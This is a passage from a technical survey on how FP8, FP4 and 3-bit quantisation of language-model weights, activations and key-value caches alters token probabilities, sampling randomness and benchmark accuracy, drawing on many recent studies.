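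The paper also reports the expected acceptance rate, which it defines as one minus the average total variation. Three published 4-bit versions of Llama models scored between 0.952 and 0.962, so their average total variation from the original models was 0.04 to 0.05. Reducing that to about 0.01 took 5 to 6.6 bits per weight, depending on the model, whereas 3.3 to 4.7 bits were enough to keep average benchmark scores within 1 per cent of the original's. A quantised model can therefore nearly match the original's scores while its token probabilities remain measurably different.

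Two further studies used small models. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B in BF16 with MXFP4 and 3-bit versions. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared simulated 4-bit and 8-bit integer copies of Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics answers that the 8-bit copy had written.

| Model and format | Reference | Text | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 5.70-bit integer weights | BF16 | 6,531 tokens from 15 prompts | 98.1% |
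| Beam, NVFP4 experts | BF16 | 2.1 million tokens of agentic sequences | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit integer weights | 8-bit integers | 36,724 tokens of mathematics | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, MXFP4 weights and activations | BF16 | sampled steps from mathematics answers | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit weights | BF16 | sampled steps from mathematics answers | 83% |

The table does not show that NVFP4 is better than MXFP4, because the models and test steps differed. Beam has 501 billion parameters and keeps its attention layers in BF16, while Athmaram and colleagues quantised all the linear layers of a 4-billion-parameter model. Their test steps were also harder, because quantised versions of the model had written two thirds of the answers the steps came from.

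Flips occur mostly when the top two logits are close. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the 15 per cent of steps with the smallest gap between them contained 94 per cent of the flips. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that rounding weights to NVFP4 affects the scores of top-ranked tokens less than those of lower-ranked ones, which also helps keep the top token the same.

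### FP8 weights and FP8 caches

The evidence for FP8 weights is thinner. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that rounding every linear-layer weight of a 28-layer model to E4M3 changed each logit by at most about one unit. The gap between two logits can therefore change by at most about two units, so a token that leads another by more than that stays ahead of it.

The same work also compares two implementations of attention in ordinary BF16 arithmetic. A simple "eager" implementation rounds its intermediate results to 16 bits, while a fused kernel keeps them in 32. When switching between them, the largest logit change averaged 2.08 units, and the greedy token changed on 8.0 per cent of prompts. A change of kernel can therefore disturb the output about as much as quantising the weights to 8 bits. The comparison is rough, because the largest logit change may fall on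 a token that the model would never produce.

Results for the FP8 cache vary much more between models. In the shared-seed test by Karvonen and colleagues, nearly all sampled tokens still matched. But *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's perplexity rose from 6.27 with a BF16 cache to 231 with vLLM's FP8 cache and 1,542 with its NVFP4 cache. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual next tokens in a fixed text. That mean therefore fell from 16 per cent to 0.4 per cent with FP8 and 0.06 per cent with NVFP4.

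Outliers in the keys and values could cause such a failure, and some models have more of them than others. When the same researchers stored the cache in four bits and gave each block of 16 values its own scale factor, the KL divergence fell 11-fold on a Llama model and 103-fold on Qwen3-8B-Base.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports an even larger discrepancy. With an FP8 cache, Qwen3-14B had a mean KL divergence of 7.61 per token, and about 40 per cent of its tokens differed at temperature zero. If the matching tokens contributed nothing, the others would average 19 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), which corresponds to a factor of more than a hundred million in probability. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to cause such a large difference in a model that still works. Badly chosen scale factors could cause it, and so could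 comparing two separately generated texts, which no longer line up after their first difference. The result is therefore a poor estimate of the usual effect of an FP8 cache, though it is a good reason to test one on each model.

### The smallest differences that the method can detect

Two BF16 runs of the same model can also differ slightly, which sets the noise floor. In *LoopKV* (2026), a study of a model that passes its text through the same layers several times, BF16 rounding alone produced a KL divergence of about 0.00006, so the researchers did their fine comparisons in 32-bit arithmetic. Beam's 0.029 is nearly five hundred times as large, so rounding noise of that size could not explain it.

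The software that computes the divergence can also add errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard functions in PyTorch, the library that most researchers use. The functions subtract nearly equal numbers, so they lose accuracy as the two distributions approach each other. For simple distributions with a true divergence near 10⁻⁷, more than 85 per cent of the 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1 per cent. The same problem appeared in 16-bit arithmetic near 10⁻³, a value that a well-quantised model could easily have.

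Preparing the quantised file is another source of variation. With *SHq*, scoring the same weights twice on one type of GPU gave bit-identical results, and switching to another type changed the divergence only slightly. But GPTQ, a common method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, produced different weights when it ran on another type of GPU. Two laboratories that apply the same GPTQ recipe to the same model on different types of GPU may therefore test different weights.

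### How quantisation raises the effective temperature

Athmaram and colleagues asked whether quantisation makes a model's choices more random at a given temperature. They measured randomness by entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. For the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, entropy is 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2.

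The researchers had the BF16 version of Qwen3-4B write 198 answers to graduate-level science questions, then fed those answers to both the BF16 and quantised versions. For each quantised version, they looked for the temperature at which the BF16 model had the same mean entropy. As a control, they added random noise to the BF16 logits, equal in size to the 3-bit model's errors at each token.

| Requested temperature | Equivalent for BF16 with random noise | Equivalent for the 3-bit model |
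|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.26 |

On average, a 3-bit Qwen3-4B sampled at temperature 0.6 is as random as the original at 0.74. The noise control stayed close to the requested temperature, so the extra randomness comes from some pattern in the quantisation errors, not just their size. For a 3-bit Qwen3-8B, the equivalent temperature was 0.78. MXFP4 also made Qwen3-4B more random, but by less.

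Near-certain tokens hardly changed, and the extra entropy came from steps where the model was already unsure. Athmaram and colleagues note that the developers of ReSET, another method, had observed the reverse in NVFP4 models, whose probabilities were too concentrated at uncertain steps. The conflict may come from how the steps were grouped. If researchers select steps where the BF16 model has high entropy, almost any altered model will have lower entropy there, just as the top scorers on one test tend to do less well on the next. Random noise produced the same pattern under this grouping. When Athmaram and colleagues grouped steps by the average entropy of the two models, the 3-bit model's probabilities were more spread out almost everywhere.

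The extra randomness made the quantised models' summaries more varied. At temperature 0.3, 72 per cent of the 3-bit model's short news summaries were unique, compared with 50 per cent for BF16 at 0.3 and 75 per cent for BF16 at 0.6. The MXFP4 model scored 86.8 at 0.3 for similarity between its summaries of the same article, compared with 95.4 for BF16 at 0.3 and 90.2 for BF16 at 0.6. An evaluation that runs both the quantised and BF16 versions at temperature 0.3 therefore does not sample them with the same diversity.

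### Why no single temperature corrects the error

Lowering the temperature helps only where quantisation has preserved the ranking of the tokens. In this example, the full-precision model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Rounding either makes these probabilities more even or puts B ahead of A. The table shows the quantised probabilities at three temperatures, with their KL divergence from the original in brackets.

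| Effect of rounding | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays first | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (0.00) | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 (0.02) | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 (0.12) |
| B overtakes A | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 (0.63) | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 (0.46) | 0.30, 0.47, 0.23 (0.34) |

Lowering the temperature completely corrects the first row. In the second row, it makes the wrong token more likely, and only raising the temperature restores some of A's probability. No temperature can make A the most likely token again, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order. A token ranked r-th can never have a probability above 1/r, so a second-ranked token can never exceed one half.

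In the 3-bit model the top token changed at 17 per cent of steps, and at most of these the original favourite dropped only to second place. At a temperature of 0.6, the mean KL divergence was 0.35 where the top token survived and 7.01 where it changed, so the changed steps carried 81 per cent of the total. (These values are much larger than Beam's partly because the researchers applied top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, and the divergence heavily penalises a discarded token that the other model keeps.)

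Athmaram and colleagues then searched for the single temperature that brought the 3-bit model closest to BF16 at temperature 0.6. The best value was 1.13, with top-p turned off, when they used all the steps, and 0.63 when they used only the steps where the 3-bit model kept BF16's top token. A temperature of 0.63 reduced the error on those steps from 0.151 to 0.129 but raised it from 1.58 to 2.45 on the others. Choosing the best temperature and top-p separately for each token removed 84 per cent of the original divergence, but that requires the full-precision model's probabilities at every step.

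Even for one model and one collection of text, the best temperature also depends on the measure used to compare the distributions. KL divergence as defined earlier penalises the quantised model for giving low probability to a token that is likely under BF16, so minimising it raises the chosen temperature. With the two distributions swapped, it penalises the quantised model for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under BF16, and the search selected 0.15, the lowest value allowed. A symmetric measure gave 0.67.

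### What resetting the sampler achieved

Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for both Qwen3 and its own quantised releases. With these settings, the 3-bit Qwen3-4B solved 23.7 per cent of 200 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Adding the penalty on already-used words that Qwen recommends for quantised models raised the score to 33.8 per cent. With a temperature of 1.01 and top-p off, the model solved 51.0 per cent. The researchers chose those settings by matching the BF16 model's probabilities, without using any answers.

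Much of the gain came from breaking loops. With the default settings, 89.0 per cent of the answers ran into the length limit, usually because the model kept repeating itself. The reset sampler reduced this to 47.5 per cent. Some cut-off answers counted as correct because the right number had appeared in them. When the researchers counted every cut-off answer as wrong, the reset raised the score from 9.5 to 36.7 per cent.

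In a larger run, with 500 problems and four answers to each, temperature affected the 3-bit model more than the original.

| Requested temperature | BF16 | 3-bit, same settings | 3-bit, reset sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 15.2% | 53.0% |
| 0.6 | 95.8% | 29.9% | 52.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.1% | 50.4% | 49.0% |

The reset brought no improvement at a requested temperature of 1.0, and the 3-bit model remained more than 40 points below the original at every temperature. The reset improved 3-bit Gemma 4 31B by 20 points, but it improved a 3-bit distilled Llama model that rarely looped by only half a point.

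The 4-bit results are quite different. At temperature 0.6, the MXFP4 version of Qwen3-4B scored 92.5 per cent on MATH, against 95.6 for BF16, and resetting the sampler didn't change its score. The loss was far larger on the harder AIME problems, at 45.8 per cent against 68.2, and the reset recovered only 2.3 points. For Qwen's own 4-bit integer release, the best-matching temperature was 0.71, and the MATH score changed from 95.3 to 94.7 per cent.

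The correctness of individual answers changed more often under MXFP4 than the average score suggests. In 1,988 paired attempts at MATH problems, the MXFP4 and BF16 models disagreed on correctness 106 times. Only BF16 was correct in 84 of these, and only MXFP4 in 22. Two BF16 runs disagreed about 67 times, so quantisation added around 39 disagreements to those that sampling alone would cause.

### Exact ties between top tokens

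The BF16 reference is also imprecise, because its logits are rounded. *FoAViS* (2026), a paper on a vision model, states that BF16 stores numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) in steps of 2^(e−7). Logits between 16 and 32 are therefore rounded to multiples of 0.125. If two tokens have true logits of 20.05 and 19.95, both become exactly 20.

The effect on sampling is small, because the two tokens' shares of their combined probability change only from 52.5 and 47.5 per cent to 50 each. Under greedy decoding, however, the logits are now tied, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. An engine that keeps the logits in 32 bits would always choose the first token.

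*Same Model, Different People* (2026) counted such ties in an audit where two language models judged people's incomes from census records. Rounding the logits of the possible answers to BF16 produced exact ties on 132 records for one model and 177 for the other. Rounding to FP16, which has three more mantissa bits and therefore a grid eight times finer, reduced the counts to 10 and 26.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that the top two logits were less than 0.1 apart at about 1 per cent of positions, and less than 0.001 apart at about one in 10,000. The share of positions thus shrinks in proportion to the gap, which supports the earlier assumption that small gaps of every size are about equally common. An answer of several thousand tokens will usually contain dozens of near-ties with gaps below 0.1.

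When the top two tokens are nearly tied, they are usually the same two tokens in both formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, layer by layer on 100 mathematics prompts. Before the final multiplication, which produces the logits, the two versions nearly always ranked the same token first. At that multiplication, agreement on the top token fell to 76 per cent among the prompts whose answers diverged, but the top two tokens were still 99 per cent the same, so the versions differed mainly in which of the two they ranked first.

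### Limits of scoring a fixed text

Teacher forcing returns the quantised model to the reference text after every token, so it cannot show what the model would have written on its own. Khan and colleagues therefore also had their 4-bit copy generate its own answers, with greedy decoding. Under teacher forcing, its top token had differed at only 3.79 per cent of positions. When it generated freely, the median answer first differed at token index 2, because the opening words of an answer are among its least certain. If the differences had been evenly spread, half of the answers would still have matched after 17 tokens. Some differences were trivial, such as a full stop instead of a colon after "step by step".

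The total mismatch between two outputs can depend mainly on how much text follows the first mismatched token. *Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction* (Luo and Yu, 2026) studied methods that delete parts of the cache instead of rounding them. In four comparisons between methods, 85 to 90 per cent of the gap in overall token mismatch came from how much of the text followed the first mismatch. An average over fixed positions does not measure this, and it can also miss failures that build up during generation. The 3-bit Qwen3-4B had the same top token as the original at 83 per cent of steps, yet most of its free-running mathematics answers ended in loops.

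Averages also give every token equal weight, whereas a behaviour may depend on very few. Whether a model refuses can depend on the first word of its reply, and a quantised model that matches the original on 97 per cent of tokens might change that word often or never. Khan and T (2026) measured only tokens that decide an answer in *One Model, Two Precisions*, by asking Qwen3-0.6B to answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Simulated 8-bit integer quantisation changed 5.0 per cent of the letters but lowered accuracy only from 49.6 to 49.5 per cent. Neither the KL divergence nor the agreement rate shows whether such changes cancel out in overall accuracy, as they nearly did here.

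## Benchmark experiments with FP8 and FP4 weights

In a benchmark run, the quantised model writes its own answers and a program marks them, so the score reflects errors that build up over a long answer.

### Answer flips behind equal accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) compared six ways of quantising a 16-bit model on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 2 per cent or less, but under five of the six schemes many answers, up to 13.6 per cent, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are answer flips, which are different from the token flips in the previous sections.

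It is odd that the changes balance. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and 3 per cent of all questions go from right to wrong. For random changes to offset this loss, wrong answers would have to change on 9 per cent of all questions. That is more than a fifth of the wrong answers, while only a twentieth of the right answers changed.

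A likely explanation is that models have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so a small error changes those answers more easily. In Khan and T's experiments, a random wrong answer from Qwen3-1.7B had higher entropy than a random right one 77 per cent of the time, which fits this explanation.

Their data also show that two copies with nearly the same accuracy can give different answers. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B answered 67.5 per cent of 8,398 multiple-choice questions correctly and a 6-bit copy 67.6 per cent, but the two chose different letters on 9.8 per cent of the questions. Many combinations of right and wrong answers fit these totals, and the table gives one of them, per 1,000 questions.

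| | 6-bit copy right | 6-bit copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy right | 640 | 35 | 675 |
| 8-bit copy wrong | 36 | 289 | 325 |
| Total | 676 | 324 | 1,000 |

Here 71 answers change between right and wrong, but the score changes by only one question. On another 27 questions, both copies give wrong answers but different letters. Sampling caused none of these differences, because Khan and T took the most probable letter as the answer.

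In a paired test, the standard error of the change in accuracy is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions. With 71 flips in 1,000 questions, it is 0.8 percentage points. It would be 2.1 points if the two copies had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions.

Later work has made flip counts easier to interpret. Felicio's link between token flips and total variation predicts the share of flips in a new compressed copy with a median error of 1.6 per cent, once one constant has been estimated from other copies of the same model. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, count only flips beyond those that a server restart, a different batch or another engine would cause. They also found that weighting tasks equally instead of by size raised the flip rate of each quantised build by a factor of 1.26 to 1.36. When they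 saw no flips in 2,400 records, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.15 per cent.

### FP8 weights and activations

Kurtić and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, called FP8 weights and activations "essentially lossless", because the differences from full precision often fell within the benchmarks' margin of error. They rounded each weight to the nearest FP8 value and gave each token's activations a separate scale factor at run time. Quantising to 8-bit integers lowered scores by an average of 1 to 3 per cent per task.

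More recent results agree. Egiazarian and colleagues measured an average of 78.65 per cent over four tasks for an FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 78.93 at 16 bits. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares BF16 and FP8 versions of a model for Indian languages on 32 benchmarks. The FP8 version scored higher on seventeen and lower on fifteen, and averaged 0.06 points higher. Only three differences exceeded two points, all on benchmarks with at most 541 questions. If a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong on a 541-question test, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so a few differences this large among 32 are not surprising.

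The developers left IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, out of the average. On this benchmark, 11.7 per cent of the FP8 responses and 10.3 per cent of the BF16 responses were empty. The prompts that produced empty responses only partly overlapped between the two formats, so the score would have mixed empty responses with failures to follow instructions.

There is therefore strong evidence that FP8 preserves average accuracy, but weaker evidence that it preserves individual answers, because an average over 32 benchmarks doesn't show how many answers flipped. This evidence also doesn't extend to an FP8 cache.

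### NVFP4 and MXFP4 on the same model

Quantising to four bits noticeably reduces accuracy. Egiazarian and colleagues quantised the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several algorithms and averaged accuracy over four tests: one of school mathematics, one of general knowledge and two of language understanding. The 16-bit model averaged 78.9 per cent.

| Algorithm | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
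|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| Round to nearest, after rotating each block | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| QuaRot (rotates much longer vectors) | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| SmoothQuant (moves outliers from activations into weights) | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| GPTQ | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| MR-GPTQ (GPTQ with block rotation and a search for better scales) | 75.8 | 73.7 |

NVFP4 did better in every row. Its average varied by about 0.3 points across five random seeds, so the last three NVFP4 scores are indistinguishable, but the three-point loss from full precision is far larger than this variation.

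The choice of quantisation algorithm made little difference to NVFP4, but MXFP4's best and worst scores were almost 11 points apart. On school mathematics alone, MXFP4 scored between 56.9 and 75.7 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent at 16 bits. Larger models lost less, keeping up to 98 or 99 per cent of their original accuracy in both formats.

Most of these scores come from simulated rounding. The model kept 0.2 to 0.3 per cent less of its accuracy on real FP4 kernels in vLLM than it did in simulation.

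### How the recipe changes an FP4 model

Rotation suits one format and not the other. The software multiplies each block by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size but different signs, and this spreads an outlier over the whole block. With four values, (8, 1, 1, 0) becomes (5, 4, 4, 3). The smaller maximum allows a smaller scale factor, which makes rounding finer. The software rotates weights and activations to match, so their product would stay the same without rounding.

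Rotation helps MXFP4 because the format's long blocks and coarse scale factors handle outliers badly. NVFP4 has shorter blocks, and its finer scale factors already preserve each block's largest value almost exactly, but rotation removes that advantage.

In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rotation in blocks of 32 raised average accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks by 1.17 points in MXFP4 and lowered it by 0.45 points in NVFP4. GPTQ improved on plain rounding by 1.32 points in MXFP4 and 0.78 points in NVFP4.

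A later study found a smaller gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 than Egiazarian and colleagues did. Its best MXFP4 version of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6 per cent on school mathematics, almost four points above the best MXFP4 result in the earlier study. Its NVFP4 score of 82.7 per cent was almost the same as the earlier 82.6. On commonsense questions, MXFP4 scored higher than NVFP4 for two of the six models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

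The researchers work at AMD, whose chips support MXFP4. They also picked the best of many recipes by benchmark score, which favours recipes that scored well by chance, so a narrow win for either format may not reflect a real difference. The more reliable finding is that the spread between recipes was at least as large as the gap between formats.

The rule for choosing scale factors also affects rounding error. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a block with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Standard NVFP4 scales the largest value to about 6 by dividing the block by a stored factor of 6.5. The 30 then becomes 4.62, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 26. If the software scales the largest value to 4 instead, the factor is 10 and FP4 can represent all four scaled values exactly. The paper's method tries both scales on every block and keeps the one with the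 smaller squared error.

This single change lowered Llama 3 8B's perplexity on a standard text collection from 8.43 to 8.30, compared with 7.54 for BF16. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity from 23.06 to 23.60. The old and new files are both valid NVFP4, so the format name does not distinguish them.

Some variants of a format even change its block length. Chhugani, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*, reduced MXFP4's accuracy gap to NVFP4 from about 10 per cent to below 1 per cent by shortening the blocks from 32 values to 16, changing the rule for rounding the scale factors, and adding a more precise factor for every 128 values. They call the result an enhanced MXFP4, but software written for the standard format could not read it correctly.

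A model may also have been trained with FP4 arithmetic. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports results for versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned with NVFP4 arithmetic in every linear layer. Averaged over 32 runs, they scored about 61 to 62 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 45 to 48 per cent on the 2025 one, close to versions fine-tuned in BF16. A model quantised only after training will not necessarily match its BF16 scores as closely.

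Identifying an FP4 model therefore requires the exact checkpoint, not just a format name such as "FP4" or "NVFP4", because the checkpoint fixes the stored weights, their scale factors and the layers that stay in 16 bits. If the activations are also in FP4, the inference engine rounds them at run time, so its rounding rule is also part of the quantisation recipe.

### Longer reasoning at three bits

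Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives quantisation errors more chances to affect the output. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on mathematics, programming and science. It used integer formats rather than FP4, and a sampling temperature of 0.6. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks and average output length in tokens for AWQ, a method that quantises only the weights and rescales the most important ones before rounding.

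| Model | BF16 | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 48.5%, 11,248 | 46.3%, 13,062 | 29.0%, 28,048 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.5%, 8,988 | 62.2%, 9,344 | 57.3%, 11,015 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 61.3%, 9,551 | 58.1%, 9,958 | 46.8%, 10,068 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 70.7%, 8,502 | 70.4%, 8,358 | 66.7%, 9,733 |
| QwQ 32B | 79.0%, 9,947 | 78.1%, 10,407 | 72.9%, 10,546 |

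At three bits, every model became less accurate and gave longer answers. The effect was largest for the smallest model, whose accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent while its answers grew from 5,156 to 23,444 tokens. The quantisation algorithm also mattered, since a 3-bit copy made with GPTQ solved 71.6 per cent of the same problems in 6,813 tokens.

The 3-bit model often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. When asked for the largest eight-digit binary number, for example, the BF16 version of the smallest model reached 255 and stopped after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit version also reached 255, but then wrote "Wait", discussed whether "eight-digit" might mean something else, and never finished. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors on the MATH problems, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95 per cent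 of the time. Abandoned correct answers accounted for 19 of the BF16 model's 72 errors and 139 of the 3-bit model's 265.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the two versions by teacher forcing. The KL divergence was largest at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest at mathematical symbols. It closely tracked the BF16 model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Words of hesitation tend to be among the candidates at uncertain steps. The higher effective temperature of 3-bit models suggests that quantisation spreads the probabilities at those steps, which would make these words more likely. Each one can start a new line of reasoning with more uncertain steps.

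An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues supports this account. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 hesitation tokens at every step. The smallest 3-bit model then solved 61.2 per cent of the MATH problems instead of 47.0, and its answers shrank to 12,900 tokens. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect, and raising the logits of the hesitation tokens made answers up to 445 per cent longer. The 61.2 per cent somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers reported the best result from eight penalty strengths. The penalty also shortened the BF16 models' answers by 6 to 10 per cent, so quantisation seems to strengthen a tendency that the models already have.

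### What holds at four bits

Using 4-bit weights had a small effect. Across the five models and two algorithms, average accuracy changed by −3.3 to +2.0 points, and average length by −4 to +16 per cent.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. Every score on the 500 MATH problems is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, which suggests that each model answered each question once. If so, the difference between two five-benchmark averages has a standard error of roughly two points. Most of the 3-bit losses are clearly larger than this, but most of the 4-bit losses are not. Eight of the ten 4-bit copies still scored below BF16, so 4-bit quantisation may cause a slight real loss.

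Rounding the activations and the cache to four bits as well was much riskier. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models lost 10.3 and 12.1 points, and their answers became 34 and 55 per cent longer. The 14-billion-parameter model lost no points. The label "four-bit" alone is therefore a poor guide to how a reasoning model will behave.

### How a token limit lowers the score

Most evaluations cut off answers after a fixed number of tokens and usually count unfinished answers as wrong. A model can therefore appear less capable just because its answers are longer. Suppose a full-precision model solves all of 100 problems, using 10,000 tokens for 60 of them, 20,000 for 30 and 30,000 for 10. A quantised version also solves every problem but needs 20 per cent more tokens.

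| Token limit | Full-precision score | Quantised score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 22,000 | 90 | 60 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 90 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 100 |

Quantisation appears to lower the score by 0, 30, 10 or 0 points, depending only on the limit, so two laboratories could test the same pair of models and reach opposite conclusions.

Tests of NVFP4 models set different limits on output length. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), which tests a new way of converting models to NVFP4, allows 8,192 new tokens, while other tests of NVFP4 reasoning models allow about 32,000. The paper's benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the full-precision QwQ 32B averaged 10,071 tokens in tests by Lotfi and colleagues. A reasoning model that wrote as much as QwQ would reach the 8,192-token limit on many questions even without quantisation.

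### NVFP4 reasoning models and ReSET

In *ReSET*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how NVFP4 itself affects reasoning. They quantised the weights and activations of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and left the cache in BF16. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and averaged over eight seeds. The table shows mean accuracy over the five models. ReSET is their method for adjusting the temperature during generation.

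| Benchmark | BF16 | NVFP4, round to nearest | NVFP4 with ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 | 65.1% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.3% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.3% | 39.2% | 40.2% |

The losses on AIME ranged from 1.4 points for Qwen3-32B to 7.9 for Qwen3-8B. The recipe again made a large difference. On AIME, NVFP4 versions of Qwen3-8B scored 53.8 per cent with block rotation, 62.5 with plain rounding and 65.2 with a recipe based on MR-GPTQ.

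The results have no error bars, but the sampling error can be estimated from the number of answers. Eight answers to each of 120 AIME problems make 960 per model, so the difference between two versions of one model has a standard error of at most about 2.2 points. For the mean over five models, it is at most about one point. The average loss of 5.2 points is therefore too large to be sampling noise, and the same is probably true of the 2.6 points that ReSET recovered. The 1.3 points it recovered on GPQA Diamond are less certain. Small gaps for single models mean little, including one case where plain NVFP4 scored 1.3 points above BF16 on LiveCodeBench.

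ReSET is based on the observation that, at a digit or an operator, the correct token usually remains the most probable in NVFP4, but a wrong one gains enough probability that the sampler occasionally picks it. A single wrong digit can make the rest of the calculation wrong. Lowering the temperature everywhere would reduce these errors, but it would also make sampling less varied at the points where alternatives need to be explored.

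ReSET therefore sets the temperature token by token. It samples at a low temperature when the entropy of the next-token distribution is below a threshold, and at 1.0 when it is above. The researchers chose the low temperature for each model and task using separate questions. The threshold is normally the 80th percentile of the model's token entropies. In an uncertain passage, even digits have a higher entropy than usual, so ReSET uses the average entropy of the current reasoning step as the threshold there. A blank line marks the start of a new step.

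With ReSET, the NVFP4 version of Qwen3-32B scored 77.5 per cent on AIME, compared with 75.8 per cent for the BF16 original. The BF16 models used the ordinary fixed temperature, so part of the gain may come from better sampling in general rather than from repairing the effects of quantisation.

Benchmarks that use greedy decoding also miss the errors that Lee and colleagues describe, because a greedy decoder never picks the second most probable token. *Replay the Curvature* uses greedy decoding and one answer to each of 15,461 questions, which removes sampling noise but also rules out these errors. A model that loses no accuracy under greedy decoding could still lose some at a temperature of 0.6, the setting people normally use for it.

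## Benchmark experiments with an FP8 key-value cache

With a quantised cache, each attention calculation uses more rounded numbers as the text gets longer. A model that keeps its accuracy with FP8 weights could therefore still lose some with an FP8 cache, especially on long documents. The main evidence comes from the 2026 vLLM study by Kübler and colleagues, engineers at AWS and Red Hat who also repaired vLLM's FP8 attention during the study.

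### Design and results of the vLLM study

The engineers ran models with weights and activations in either BF16 or FP8, and tested each version with both a BF16 and an FP8 cache. The runs with an FP8 cache also used FP8 for the attention arithmetic, so their results show the combined effect of both changes.

The tests with long prompts and short answers used MRCR, which asks a model to retrieve a specific item from a very long conversation. The engineers ran it five times at each prompt length and combined the scores into the area under the curve, a kind of average over lengths. The other tests had short prompts and long answers, often tens of thousands of tokens. They covered mathematics (AIME 2025 and MATH-500), science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench), and the engineers ran each one five or ten times.

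All runs used the sampling settings that each model's developers recommend and left the cache's scale factors at 1.0. In the table, recovery is the score with an FP8 cache as a percentage of the score with a BF16 cache.

| Model | Test | GPU | Effect of the FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Reasoning | Hopper | Loss of at most 1 to 2 points, lowest recovery 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Reasoning | Blackwell | Average change of about a point or less |
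| Qwen3.5-27B | Reasoning | Hopper | Loss of at most 0.7 points, lowest recovery 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | MRCR to 128,000 tokens | Hopper | Recovery 97–98% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | MRCR to 256,000 tokens | Hopper | Recovery 94% with BF16 weights, 98% with FP8 weights |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | MRCR to 256,000 tokens | Blackwell | Recovery 93% with BF16 weights, 96% with FP8 weights |
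| Qwen3.5-27B | MRCR to 1 million tokens | Hopper | Full recovery |

The reasoning losses are small enough to be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so five repeats give 990 answers per configuration, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so even ten repeats leave a standard error of up to 4.1 points, which is too large to rule out a real loss of a few points.

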